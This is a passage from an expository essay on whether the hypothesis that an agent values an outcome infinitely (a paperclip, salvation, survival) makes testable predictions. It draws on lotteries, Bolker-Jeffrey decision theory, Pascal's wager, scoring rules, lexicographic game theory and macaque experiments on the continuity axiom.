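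More specific hypotheses remain testable. An agent that values a paperclip infinitely must strictly prefer a 1/2,000 chance of one to a coffee, so choosing the coffee refutes the hypothesis even if the choice reveals only a weak preference. An agent with W = 1,000 must strictly prefer the coffee, so choosing the chance of a paperclip refutes that hypothesis. Assuming that the agent is completely indifferent can't save either hypothesis, because both specify how much better a paperclip is than a coffee.

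The observer learns more if the agent can also declare that it has no preference. Acts 1 and 2 give the same chance of a paperclip, but mankind does better under Act 2:

| Agent | If it must choose | If it can also declare no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, with mankind second | Act 2 | Act 2 |
| Finite W, also values mankind | Act 2 | Act 2 |
| One-zero | Either act | No preference |
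| Literal infinity | Either act | No preference |

If the agent can declare indifference, this choice can test the one-zero theory and literal infinity, but it can't distinguish the lexicographic agent from one with a finite weight. A declaration is also a self-report rather than a choice, and Gilboa and colleagues note that economists tend to mistrust self-reports.

In other choices, a reliable observation of indifference could prove that W is finite. Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, shows that if an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and there are only three outcomes, a single indifference between two different lotteries establishes continuity. This is because independence makes the agent's indifference lines straight and parallel, so one line determines the rest. For example, an agent that is indifferent between a certain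 coffee and a 1/500 chance of a paperclip, with nothing otherwise, must have W = 500. An agent that values the paperclip infinitely and prefers coffee to nothing is never indifferent between two different lotteries over these three outcomes.

With four outcomes, Bauch's condition requires at least three equally good lotteries that don't lie on a single line, so one indifference between two lotteries isn't enough. Suppose one coin flip results in either both the paperclip and survival or neither, and another results in either the paperclip alone or survival alone. Kind Clippet is indifferent between them because each gives an even chance of a paperclip and an even chance of survival. But any lotteries that Kind Clippet considers equally good lie on a single line, so its preferences don't meet the condition.

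### Two ways of making no predictions

The objector on LessWrong claimed that the theory of infinite utility "makes no meaningful predictions". If this means that the theory rules nothing out, the claim is false for an agent that puts the paperclip first and whose probabilities we know, since one accepted trade would refute the theory. The claim is true for literally infinite utility when the agent gives every act some chance of producing a paperclip. It also applies to the objector's own alternative if W is left unspecified, because saying that some finite W exists adds nothing testable to completeness, transitivity and strong independence.

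The claim could instead mean that anything the infinite theory rules out is also ruled out by some finite rival. In that sense, the objector is right about the lexicographic theory, because any accepted trade that refutes an infinite weight also refutes every finite weight above a certain size. But no single finite rival rules out all such trades, since any finite weight W still allows the agent to give up a small enough chance of a paperclip for a coffee.

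If the possible offers have a limit, a single rival with a finite W can match all of the infinite agent's refusals. Gilboa and colleagues, following the economist Alfred Marshall, remark that nobody expects to observe how much petrol households would buy if a car cost $10 and a gallon $5,000. Similarly, an observer may never be able to offer an agent more than one coffee, or to ask it to give up less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a paperclip. An agent with a W of two trillion would then refuse every trade that the infinite agent refuses.

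## What can be predicted when the agent's beliefs are unknown?

The tests so far require knowing how likely the agent thinks each act is to lead to outcome X. An observer who sees only what the agent does can rule out much less. Suppose Clippet throws her only paperclip into a furnace. This is consistent with her valuing having a paperclip infinitely only if she believes that the furnace turns one paperclip into two, and the observer doesn't know whether she believes that.

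### Beliefs to fit any ranking

Suppose an observer watches an agent choose between n acts, two at a time, and the choices form a consistent ranking. The observer can then suppose that the agent gives the act ranked k-th from the bottom the probability

P(X) = k/(n + 1).

Higher-ranked acts now have higher chances of X, so the agent has chosen as an agent that values X infinitely should. For example, Clippet may prefer burning her paperclip to selling it, and selling it to locking it in a safe. These preferences make sense if she thinks she has a ¾ chance of ending up with a paperclip by burning it, ½ by selling it and ¼ by locking it away. Dividing by n + 1 keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the beliefs satisfy regularity.

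The beliefs are strange but consistent. Clippet might think the world is in one of four equally likely states. In the first, all three acts lead to a paperclip; in the second, only burning and selling do; in the third, only burning does; and in the fourth, none do.

The observer can still test only whether Clippet's choices are consistent. If she also chose the safe over burning, her choices would form a cycle, and no set of probabilities would fit them. Even this test assumes that her beliefs stay the same between choices. If she locks the paperclip away on Monday and burns it on Tuesday, she may have learned something about the furnace overnight.

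The test isn't trivial, because an agent could fail it. People sometimes argue that theorems guarantee consistency in any competent agent, because an agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorem exists.

An observer who offers the agent coin flips and raffles over the acts learns more about its preferences but still can't separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a person with ordinary tastes satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and gives a walk utility 0.2, a coffee 0.5 and a concert 0.8. We can also describe this person as caring only about paperclips and believing that a walk leads to one with probability 0.2, a coffee 0.5 and a concert 0.8. Every gamble among the three has the same expected utility under both descriptions.

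### Many gods

The oldest version of this problem is the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager, which Diderot raised in the eighteenth century. Pascal's decision table has only one god, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Martin's (1983) "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

Suppose a person gives a 2% probability to Pascal's God and 1% to the perverse master, and always takes the highest chance of salvation. Wagering gives a 2% chance of salvation and not wagering gives 1%, so the person wagers. If the probabilities were reversed, the person wouldn't wager. The value of salvation is the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only that someone values it infinitely can't predict whether that person will wager.

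One reply, called "ecumenical" in the encyclopedia, is that if the infinite rewards all come from gods, a person should at least choose one of the religions. The encyclopedia's objection is that the reward could come from a machine that gives infinite pleasure to everybody, whatever they believe. Such a machine would raise every option's chance of infinite reward by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the person's choice under the highest-chance rule. The perverse master is a more serious problem because he reverses the effect of the person's conduct on the chances.

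Duncan (2018), in *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, criticizes an "ambitious" version of the objection, in which several gods each offer infinite utility, so no single choice is best. That version relies on the ties that literal infinity produces. The perverse master example works without ties, because the master can reverse the choice of someone who compares the chances carefully.

Bartha tried to limit which beliefs are acceptable by requiring that a person's beliefs form a certain kind of stable equilibrium. He considered a jealous god, an indifferent one, and various nice and perverse ones, and argued that a person who meets this requirement should wager on the jealous god. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* objects that the requirement is poorly motivated and that other kinds of god deserve just as much consideration. Even if Bartha is right about what people should believe, an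 observer needs to know what someone actually believes to predict what they will do.

### Is infinite utility to blame?

The same construction works for a one-zero agent, since its expected utility is P(X). It also works for an agent with a finite weight W, if the observer assumes that the acts serve its lesser values equally well. The construction needs only two outcomes with different utilities. If a theorist can choose the agent's beliefs freely, expected utility theory fits every consistent ranking of acts, whether or not any utility is infinite.

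Fixing the beliefs doesn't solve the problem if the theorist can still choose how to describe the outcomes. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers going to Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to going to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular, but he might think it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have gone to Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, he has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

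A theorist can remove any circle of preferences in this way, and then transitivity rules out nothing. Broome answers that we should count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This may work for a theory of rational choice, but it helps less in describing an agent like Clippet, whose values nobody would call reasonable.

Members of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have had a similar argument about whether every behaviour maximizes some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent, meaning that they act as if they maximized expected utility. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that this doesn't tell us much. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches. If we give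 utility 1 to the exact history of twitches that the creature produces and 0 to every other history, the creature maximizes expected utility.

Whatever an agent does, we can describe it as a one-zero agent, which assigns utility 1 to some outcome X and 0 to everything else, by letting X be the history in which it behaves exactly as it does. We could equally say that it values that history infinitely. So the claim that an agent values something infinitely, without specifying what, has no empirical content, and neither does the claim that it maximizes some utility function over whole histories.

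The replies mostly accepted this. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), concluded that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the definitions he had used. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and pursuing a goal.

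Whether a utility function helps us predict behavior depends mainly on when the theorist chooses it. We can't write down the twitching creature's perfect history until it has finished twitching, so we can't use the theory to predict where it will twitch next. When we say that Clippet values a paperclip infinitely, however, we specify outcome X in advance. If we also know her beliefs, we can work out what she should do tomorrow.

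### Changing probability and utility together

The redescriptions so far have changed either the beliefs or the outcomes. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), a theorist can also change the probabilities and utilities together without changing any preference.

Jeffrey's agent has preferences among propositions instead of lotteries. It prefers one proposition to another if it would rather the first were true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the utility of the swim is the average of the utilities of swimming with cramp and swimming without it, weighted by how likely each is given the swim. In general, if A and B can't both be true,

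U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory, the agent must compare gambles that attach any probability to any outcome. Broome points out that some of these are causally impossible, such as a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about the world and never has to consider such gambles, but as a result its preferences contain less information.

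The mathematician Ethan Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave the theorem that says how much freedom is left. If P and U fit an agent's preferences, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d) and U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d),

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the ranking the right way up. The new probabilities must also add up to 1, and cU(A) + d must be positive for every A that could be true. If c is 0, this is the ordinary freedom to choose a unit and a zero point for utility. If c isn't 0, the probabilities change too.

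Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z will happen. We multiply each outcome's probability by 10 minus its utility, which gives 0, 4 and 2.5. We divide these numbers by their total, 6.5, so that they add up to 1. We then replace each utility U with 1/(10 − U).

| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | ∞ |
| Y | 0.4 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 5 | 0.385 | 0.2 |

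An outcome with a utility of 10 has become one with infinite utility and no chance of happening. Yet the ranking of all the propositions that we can build from X, Y and Z is the same as before:

| Proposition | Utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | ∞ |
| X or Z | 5.83 | 0.240 |
| Z | 5 | 0.200 |
| X, Y or Z | 3.5 | 0.154 |
| Y or Z | 2.78 | 0.138 |
| X or Y | 2 | 0.125 |
| Y | 0 | 0.100 |

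The order stays the same because 1/(10 − U) rises whenever U does. But under the usual rule that 0 × ∞ is 0, X would add nothing to "X or Y", which would then be worth 0.1, the same as Y alone. That would change the agent's preferences, since it originally preferred "X or Y" to Y. To preserve them, we have to count X's new probability times its new utility as 1/65, or about 0.0154.

Replacing 10 with a slightly larger value in the calculation shows where this number comes from. With 10.01, X gets a probability of about 0.000154 and a utility of 100, so their product is about 0.0154. With 10.0001, the probability is about a hundred times smaller and the utility is a hundred times larger, so the product hardly changes. Using exactly 10 gives the limit of this series, which falls just outside Bolker's theorem because cU + d is 0 for X and the theorem requires it to be positive. Broome notes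 that one of the theory's axioms excludes probability 0 for anything that could be true. Under this axiom, if the agent prefers A to B and they can't both be true, "A or B" must rank strictly between them.

The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* identifies each equivalent description of an agent by a single number, λ. Setting the utility of "X, Y or Z" at 0 turns the three utilities into 6.5, −3.5 and 1.5. Each new probability is then the old one times 1 + λU, where U is the outcome's utility on this scale. For this agent, λ can range from −1/6.5, which gives the case above, to 1/3.5. At the upper end, Y has a probability of 0 and a utility of −∞, while X and Z have probabilities of about 0.286 and 0.714. The same preferences therefore fit an agent that values one outcome infinitely but thinks it can't happen, an agent that thinks the same of an infinitely bad outcome, and any number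 of agents in between with finite utilities. According to the entry, Jeffrey saw this freedom as an advantage of his theory.

None of these descriptions means that the agent would take every chance of X, however small. It prefers Z to "X or Y", although on the original figures "X or Y" carries a one-in-five chance of X. An agent with those beliefs that put X first would prefer "X or Y". In the new description, the agent can rank Z higher only because X has zero probability. If an experimenter offered a real raffle with X as the prize and Y for the losers, this agent would keep Z unless the chance of winning was above one half. So for choices between known chances, its value for X is finite.

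Broome also explains that unbounded utilities needn't mean that anything is extremely desirable. If an agent has better and better prospects with utilities of 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, the same transformation turns these into 1, 10, 100 and so on without limit. Bolker's theorem still covers this case, because no prospect has a utility of 10.

### Where knowledge of the beliefs can come from

Jeffrey's preferences do determine the probabilities when utility is unbounded both above and below, because c must then be 0. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that the probabilities can also be made unique by treating comparisons of probability as basic facts about the agent, alongside its preferences. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem of this kind in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. From a ranking of how desirable things are and a separate ranking of how likely they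 are, he derives unique probabilities, and utilities that are unique apart from the unit and zero point. He thinks it is a mistake to try to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire.

An observer needs evidence about the agent's beliefs that doesn't come from the choices the theory is supposed to explain. The simplest source is an experiment with known chances, such as a raffle in which the agent can count the tickets. The infinite theory requires unusually little of this evidence, because the observer only needs to know which act the agent thinks has the higher chance of X. If the observer and the agent both know that a new lock makes the paperclip safer, the observer can predict that the agent will give up a coffee for the lock, even if the observer doesn't know how much safer the lock makes it.

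When nobody has announced the chances, economists ask people to report their beliefs and reward them for accuracy. Clippet would want a £10 reward only as a means to a paperclip, so the observer would first need to know what she believes £10 can do. The observer could avoid this by rewarding her with extra chances of a paperclip instead.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, describe a suitable scheme. The agent makes a prediction and gets a fixed prize if its error is smaller than a random number. Otherwise it gets a smaller prize. For Clippet, the prize is a paperclip and the smaller prize is nothing. Suppose she reports a probability r that it will rain, and her error is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. If the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and she really believes that the probability of rain is q, her chance of winning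 is

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Her chance of getting a paperclip is highest when her report, r, equals the probability she believes, q, so she should report what she believes. If q = 0.7, an honest report gives her a 79% chance of a paperclip, and reporting 0.9 gives her 75%. An agent that assigned the paperclip literally infinite utility would have no reason to be honest, since both reports would give it infinite expected utility.

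The formula assumes that Clippet has no other way to get a paperclip. If she already has one and rain might rust it, she is more likely to need the prize when it rains. Suppose she thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and that without the prize she will end up with no paperclip 30% of the time if it rains and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Her best report is then 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. This is her probability of rain given that she needs the prize, which is higher than the 0.5 she assigns to rain overall.

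The same arithmetic appeared in Jeffrey's theory. On a scale where a paperclip is worth 1, rain has a utility of 0.7 for her and dry weather 0.9. To get her report, we multiply each probability by how far the utility falls short of 1, as we did before with 10. The experimenter can avoid the problem by asking about events that make no difference to whether she has a paperclip.

The registration for *Replication* (2025) describes a planned check of whether people respond to this kind of reward as the theory predicts. Participants predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, which draws 6 numbers out of 59, so the researchers know the true probabilities and can compare them with what the participants report.

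We can't replace the agent's reports by finding the raffle that it thinks is exactly as good as an act, because inferring its beliefs from that raffle assumes the theory under test. Suppose an agent switches from Act 2 to a raffle for a paperclip when the chance of winning passes 0.90. If it values the paperclip infinitely, it gives Act 2 a 0.90 chance of a paperclip. But an agent with W = 50 that gives Act 2 the same chance switches only when the chance of winning passes 0.90 + 0.80/50 = 0.916, because it also cares about the 80% chance that mankind survives, which the raffle doesn't offer. An observer who assumed that this agent valued the paperclip infinitely would wrongly conclude that it gave Act 2 a 0.916 chance of a paperclip.

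Using both methods solves this problem. The experimenter can ask the agent how likely Act 2 would be to produce a paperclip for somebody else in the same position, and reward accuracy with a chance of a paperclip. Both agents should report 0.90. An agent that values the paperclip infinitely should also switch to the raffle at 0.90. If the agent switches only at 0.916, this refutes the infinite theory, and the difference of 0.016 implies that W is 50.

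## Do the theories predict different behaviour against an opponent?

So far, the chance of a paperclip has depended on urns, raffles and furnaces, which don't respond to what the agent values, but a thief might. If he knows that the agent will do anything to keep its paperclip, he will expect it to be guarded and may not try to steal it. But if he never tries, the agent has no reason to guard it.

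In such situations, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The strategies can be mixed, meaning that a player may leave the choice to chance.

### The guarding game

Suppose the agent can guard its paperclip or leave it for an outing worth 1. At the same time, a thief decides whether to stay at home or try to steal the paperclip.

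| | Thief stays at home | Thief attempts a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guards | Agent keeps the paperclip; thief gets 0 | Agent keeps the paperclip; thief gets −1 |
| Agent leaves | Agent keeps the paperclip and has the outing; thief gets 0 | Agent loses the paperclip but has the outing; thief gets 1 |

Let p be the chance that the agent leaves and q the chance that the thief makes an attempt. An attempt gives the thief p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so he should make one if p is above ½ and stay at home if it is below. At ½ he is indifferent. The agent keeps the paperclip with probability 1 − pq and goes on the outing with probability p.

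An agent with a finite weight W above 1 has an expected utility of W(1 − pq) + p. This changes by 1 − Wq per unit increase in p, so the agent should leave if q is below 1/W and guard if q is above it. If the thief never came, the agent would always leave, so the thief should come. If the thief always came, the agent would always guard, so the thief should stay at home. The only equilibrium is p = ½ and q = 1/W, where both players are indifferent.

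The agent therefore leaves the paperclip half the time, even if it values the paperclip at a million outings, because p has to make the thief indifferent and so depends only on the thief's payoffs. W instead determines how often the thief attempts a theft, which is half the time if W is 2 and once in a million times if W is a million.

A lexicographic agent, which considers its lesser values only when the chances of a paperclip are equal, compares lists of the form (1 − pq, p). If there is any chance that the thief comes (q > 0), the agent's only best choice is to guard, but then the thief should never come. If there is no chance (q = 0), its only best choice is to leave, but then the thief should always come. These cases cover every q, so the game has no equilibrium.

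The one-zero agent cares only about 1 − pq. If q is zero, it is indifferent between guarding and leaving, and the thief is willing to stay at home as long as p is at most ½. Every such p, together with q = 0, is an equilibrium. There are no others, because any chance of an attempt would make the agent guard all the time, and the thief would then stay at home.

If the paperclip has literally infinite utility, the agent's expected utility is ∞ unless it is certain to lose the paperclip. All the one-zero agent's equilibria remain, and there are also equilibria in which p is ½ and q is any number below 1, because the thief is indifferent and the agent gets ∞ from either act.

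When the thief is certain to come (q = 1), the result depends on how we define equilibrium for a mixed strategy. If we compare whole strategies, any p from ½ up to but not including 1 is an equilibrium, because the agent still has some chance of keeping the paperclip and hence infinite expected utility. If each act the agent might take must instead be best by itself, these equilibria disappear, because leaving is worth only 1. The two definitions agree for ordinary utilities because those satisfy the independence axiom, which literally infinite utility violates.

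### Why a thief makes a difference

For any finite record of choices between fixed lotteries, we can choose a W large enough to match the lexicographic agent's choices. But in the guarding game, the thief's equilibrium strategy depends on W, so changing W also changes the lottery.

By leaving, the agent gains 1 unit of lesser value and lowers its chance of keeping the paperclip by q. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/q, which equals W at the equilibrium. If we raise W, the thief comes less often, until the outing is again worth exactly the risk, so no finite W is large enough to keep the agent at home. The thief can't make the lexicographic agent indifferent by lowering the risk, because that agent guards the paperclip whenever the risk is above zero and goes out only when the risk is zero.

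This argument works only if the thief can choose arbitrarily small chances. Suppose he decides by drawing a ticket from a box of 1,000, so that q must be a whole number of thousandths. An agent with W above 1,000 will then guard whenever q is above zero and leave when q is zero. The game has no equilibrium for this agent either, so the difference between the two theories disappears.

As W grows, the finite agent's equilibrium approaches p = ½ and q = 0. This limit is an equilibrium for the one-zero agent but not for the lexicographic agent, which would always go out if the thief never came. So the one-zero agent is a better guide to how a finite agent with a very large W behaves in equilibrium, even though the lexicographic agent shares the finite agent's interest in outings.

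### Equilibrium without continuity

John Nash used fixed-point theorems to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012) recounts. The guarding game is finite, with two players and two acts each, so the lexicographic agent must violate one of the proof's assumptions.

The lexicographic agent's preferences violate continuity. The proof requires that if an act is a best reply to each of a series of strategies, it is also a best reply to the strategy that the series approaches. For the lexicographic agent, guarding is the best reply when the chance of an attempt is 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, but not when it is zero. The best reply of an agent with a finite W changes when the chance is 1/W. At that point the agent is indifferent between guarding and not guarding, which allows the mixed equilibrium to exist.

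Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, remarks that continuity is "vital in proving the existence of a Nash equilibrium". He is discussing agents whose probabilities, not utilities, are lexicographic or infinitesimal. He says that the uses of continuity he knows of don't have the specific form of his own examples, so his remark gives a reason to expect trouble but doesn't prove it.

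An equilibrium can also exist without continuity, as it does for the agent with literally infinite utility. *Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* (2022) restates a theorem by Morgan and Scalzo that replaces continuity with a weaker condition on the players' payoffs. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) describes other approaches, such as allowing a larger class of mixed strategies or redefining the players' utilities at the points where those utilities jump.

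### Fishburn's counterexamples

Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1971) disproves the claim that lexicographic utilities are "perfectly satisfactory for game theory". It does so with games as small as the guarding game. These games are zero-sum, which means that the opponent's preferences are the exact reverse of the agent's. The mathematician Robert Thrall had made the claim in 1954, when he explained Hausner's theory. Fishburn reports that several prominent writers repeated it and that Thrall's argument had at first convinced him too.

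We can picture his first game with two boxes. The opponent puts either a paperclip in the left box or a coffee in the right one, and the agent opens one box. If the agent opens the left box with probability a and the opponent fills it with probability p, the agent's expected utility is

(ap, (1 − a)(1 − p)).

If there is any chance of a paperclip, the agent should always open the left box. The opponent should then always fill the right box. But then the agent would switch to the right box, and the opponent would respond by switching to the left. There is no equilibrium, as in the guarding game.

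The agent doesn't even have a safest strategy. If it opens the left box 1% of the time, the worst the opponent can do is put the coffee in the right box, which leaves the agent a 99% chance of getting it. Opening the left box once in a million times raises this guarantee to 99.9999%. But if the agent never opens the left box, the opponent can leave the paperclip there, and the agent gets nothing. So whatever chance the agent gives to opening the left box, a smaller chance above zero would be better. With ordinary utilities, a finite zero-sum game always has a strategy with the best guarantee.

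In another of Fishburn's games, both players have a best guarantee but there is still no equilibrium. Suppose each player chooses left or right. The agent gets a paperclip if the choices match, and it gets a coffee whenever it chooses left. Each player gets their best guarantee by choosing left or right with equal probability. But if the opponent does this, the agent has an even chance of a paperclip whichever it chooses, so it always chooses left for the coffee. The opponent should then respond by always choosing right.

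An opponent can make an agent with a finite W above 1 indifferent between left and right. If a coffee is worth 1, the opponent does this by choosing left with probability ½ − 1/(2W), which lowers the agent's chance of a match on the left by just enough to cancel the value of the coffee. The agent can then mix its choices equally. A lexicographic agent can't be made indifferent, because any difference in the chance of a paperclip outweighs the coffee, and when there is no difference, the agent prefers the coffee.

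Fishburn shows that part of the standard theory still holds. If a zero-sum game with lexicographic utilities has an equilibrium, each player's equilibrium strategy gives their best guarantee, and all the equilibria are equally good. He nevertheless concludes that game theory without continuity seems "rather barren". His examples justify this view of equilibrium, but some games still have an obvious safe choice. In the guarding game, an agent that prepares for the worst will always guard, whether its utilities are lexicographic or it has a finite W above 1. Preparing for the worst therefore gives a prediction but can't separate the two theories.

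### Restoring an equilibrium

Allowing infinitesimal probabilities can restore an equilibrium. In *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games*, Harremoës (2009) proves that a finite two-person zero-sum game with surreal payoffs has an equilibrium if players can mix their acts with surreal probabilities. He couldn't prove it for games with several players, because the usual fixed-point results rely on the real numbers. In *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders*, Rass, König and colleagues (2021) point out that Nash's theorem also holds for hyperreal payoffs if the players' probabilities can be hyperreal too.

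The guarding game isn't zero-sum, but we can check its equilibrium directly. Suppose a paperclip is worth ω and the thief comes with probability 1/ω. If the agent goes out with probability p, its expected utility is ω(1 − p/ω) + p = ω, so it is indifferent between all values of p. The thief is indifferent when p = ½. This is the finite agent's equilibrium with W replaced by ω. It isn't an equilibrium for an agent that prefers even an infinitesimal chance of a paperclip to an outing, because that agent would guard whenever the probability of the thief coming was above zero.

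It is unclear what a thief does if he comes with probability 1/ω. Harremoës points out that we can't use frequencies to distinguish probabilities that differ infinitesimally, so we couldn't tell 1/ω from zero by recording the thief's visits. We could treat 1/ω as the agent's belief about the thief. In Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's (1991) lexicographic probability systems, a person has a main hypothesis and one or more less important ones. The agent's main hypothesis might be that the thief stays at home, and the second that he attempts a theft. Halpern explains that such a system behaves roughly like the main probability plus an infinitesimal multiple of the second. This makes sense of the agent's caution, but it doesn't give the thief a way to use dice to decide whether to come.

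Rass and colleagues also propose changing the definition of equilibrium. Under their definition, a player can't upset an equilibrium by pursuing a lesser goal if the opponent could respond by harming a more important one. In the guarding game, this allows equilibria in which the agent stays at home at least half the time and the thief never comes. The agent could gain by going out more often, but if the thief then came, the agent would be less likely to keep the paperclip. The resulting equilibria are exactly those of the one-zero agent, so this definition restores a prediction but doesn't distinguish the lexicographic agent from one with no lesser values.

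### What an observer could learn

Nobody can observe that a game has no equilibrium. On any afternoon, the agent either guards or leaves, and the thief either comes or doesn't. All four combinations have a positive probability for every finite W above 1, so none refutes the finite theory. The lexicographic theory doesn't exclude any of them either, unless we know what the agent believes about the thief. If the agent leaves when it thinks the thief might come, this refutes the lexicographic theory, but the observer could have learned the same thing by offering the agent a fixed lottery.

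It seems more reasonable to give up the assumption that players always reach an equilibrium than to conclude from it, without watching anybody, that no lexicographic agent ever plays this game. The assumption is about how players respond to each other as well as what they value, and the thief can't choose 1/W unless he knows W.

If we assume equilibrium, the finite theory predicts frequencies. An agent that leaves on only 10% of afternoons over a long period doesn't fit a finite W above 1 and these payoffs, though an observer couldn't tell whether the mistake was about the agent's values or about equilibrium. Even if the agent leaves exactly half the time, the observer can't infer the size of W from that and has to count the thief's attempts. With W = 1,000, the chance of seeing no attempt in 3,000 afternoons is about 5%, so a record that long without attempts would be evidence for a larger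 W.

Players who haven't reached an equilibrium may still learn from experience. In a process called fictitious play, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as probabilities and chooses the best reply. Suppose the agent gets a new paperclip every afternoon. On the first afternoon, the agent goes out and the thief stays at home. On the second, the agent goes out again and the thief takes the paperclip. The agent now stays in to guard. The thief tries twice more, then stops because the agent has stayed in often enough to deter him.

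A lexicographic agent then guards forever, because three attempts out of any number of afternoons is still more than zero. The thief stays at home forever, so the agent could safely go out. Rass and colleagues show that in games with lexicographic payoffs, this kind of learning can lead to a result that isn't a Nash equilibrium. An agent with W = 1,000 guards only until the three attempts make up less than one in 1,000 of the afternoons on record, so it goes out after about 3,000 afternoons.

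## What have experiments and everyday choices shown?

One accepted trade can refute the claim that an agent values an outcome infinitely, while a refusal only raises the lowest finite weight consistent with the agent's choices. The most informative studies therefore offer people or animals a trade they might accept.

### Monkeys and fruit juice

The most direct test of the continuity axiom used four male rhesus macaques. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues trained each monkey over more than 10,000 trials to choose between two options on a screen. Two of the monkeys saw horizontal bars, with height showing the amount of fruit juice and width showing the chance of getting it. The other two saw the same kind of information in a different display. The largest reward was 0.5 ml of juice for the first pair and 0.9 ml for the second.

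In the basic test, the researchers picked three amounts of juice, such as 0.5 ml, 0.25 ml and nothing. The monkey could take the middle amount for certain, or a gamble that gave the largest amount with probability p and the smallest otherwise. They varied p in steps of about 0.1. A monkey that valued the largest amount infinitely more than the middle one would take the gamble at every p. A monkey that couldn't bear any risk of the smallest amount would never take it.

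Monkeys don't always make the same choice twice, so the researchers counted an option as preferred if the monkey chose it significantly more than half the time, using a binomial test at the 5% level. To comply with the axiom, a monkey had to prefer the certain juice at one or more values of p, prefer the gamble at one or more others, and choose the gamble more often as p rose. All four monkeys met these conditions for every set of amounts.

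The researchers then fitted a curve to the choices and took the point where it crossed 50% as the indifference point. When they raised the certain reward from 0.25 to 0.35 ml, the monkeys required a higher chance of the largest reward before they would gamble. Cutting the largest reward from 0.5 to 0.4 ml had the same effect. The indifference points differed between monkeys and drifted over the months. They also fell within a session, by 0.02 or 0.03 on average for two monkeys and 0.10 for the others, perhaps because the animals had already drunk a lot of juice. Two of the monkeys went on to harder tests, in which either the middle option or all three options were gambles. The researchers found an indifference point each time.

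These results refute the infinite hypothesis for these rewards. The smallest chance of the largest reward in the tests was about one in ten, and each monkey chose the middle reward over the gamble at some chance at least that high. If the monkey maximized expected utility, it valued the largest reward less than ten times as much as the middle one, measuring both from the smallest. But if a monkey had taken the gamble every time, any weight above ten would have explained its choices as well as an infinite one. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge that proving a strict violation of the axiom would take infinitely many tests, but add that a violation within the range of differences an animal can notice might still be biologically relevant.

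The limit of ten depends on the independence axiom, which macaques don't fully satisfy. In *Risky choice*, three macaques rarely reversed their preferences in tests of independence, but the strength of their preferences often changed. A model in which the animals distort probabilities explained their choices better than expected utility did. If a monkey treats a 10% chance as if it were 5%, the largest reward could be worth up to twenty times the middle one, which is still a finite amount.

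A theorist who says that salvation is infinitely good or death infinitely bad can accept all these results, because nobody thought that half a millilitre of juice was infinitely better than a quarter. Continuity applies to every set of three outcomes that the agent ranks, and the juice experiments tested only one kind. The worst outcome for these monkeys on any trial was little or no juice. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had tested the axiom in humans. Experimenters couldn't offer people gambles on death or salvation anyway, so the evidence about such outcomes comes from risks that people already take and from their answers to hypothetical questions.

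### Small chances of death

The economist Kenneth Arrow considered an offer of one cent with a small chance of death. Under the continuity axiom, a person who prefers a cent to nothing must accept the offer if the chance of death is low enough. Arrow granted that this sounds outrageous at first, but he kept the axiom.

His example is less outrageous than it sounds, because people run small risks for small gains every day. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, mention that when people say they would never trade life for money, a common reply is to ask whether they would cross the street to collect $1,000. Anyone who crosses accepts some risk from the traffic.

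This refutes the claim that the person regards death as infinitely bad, but only if they believe that crossing raises their overall chance of dying. Most people crossing a street probably don't think about the risk, and others may treat it as zero. Some might also expect the money to prolong their life, for example by paying for medical treatment. Arrow's cent is a better test than $1,000 in this respect, because a cent buys hardly any safety.

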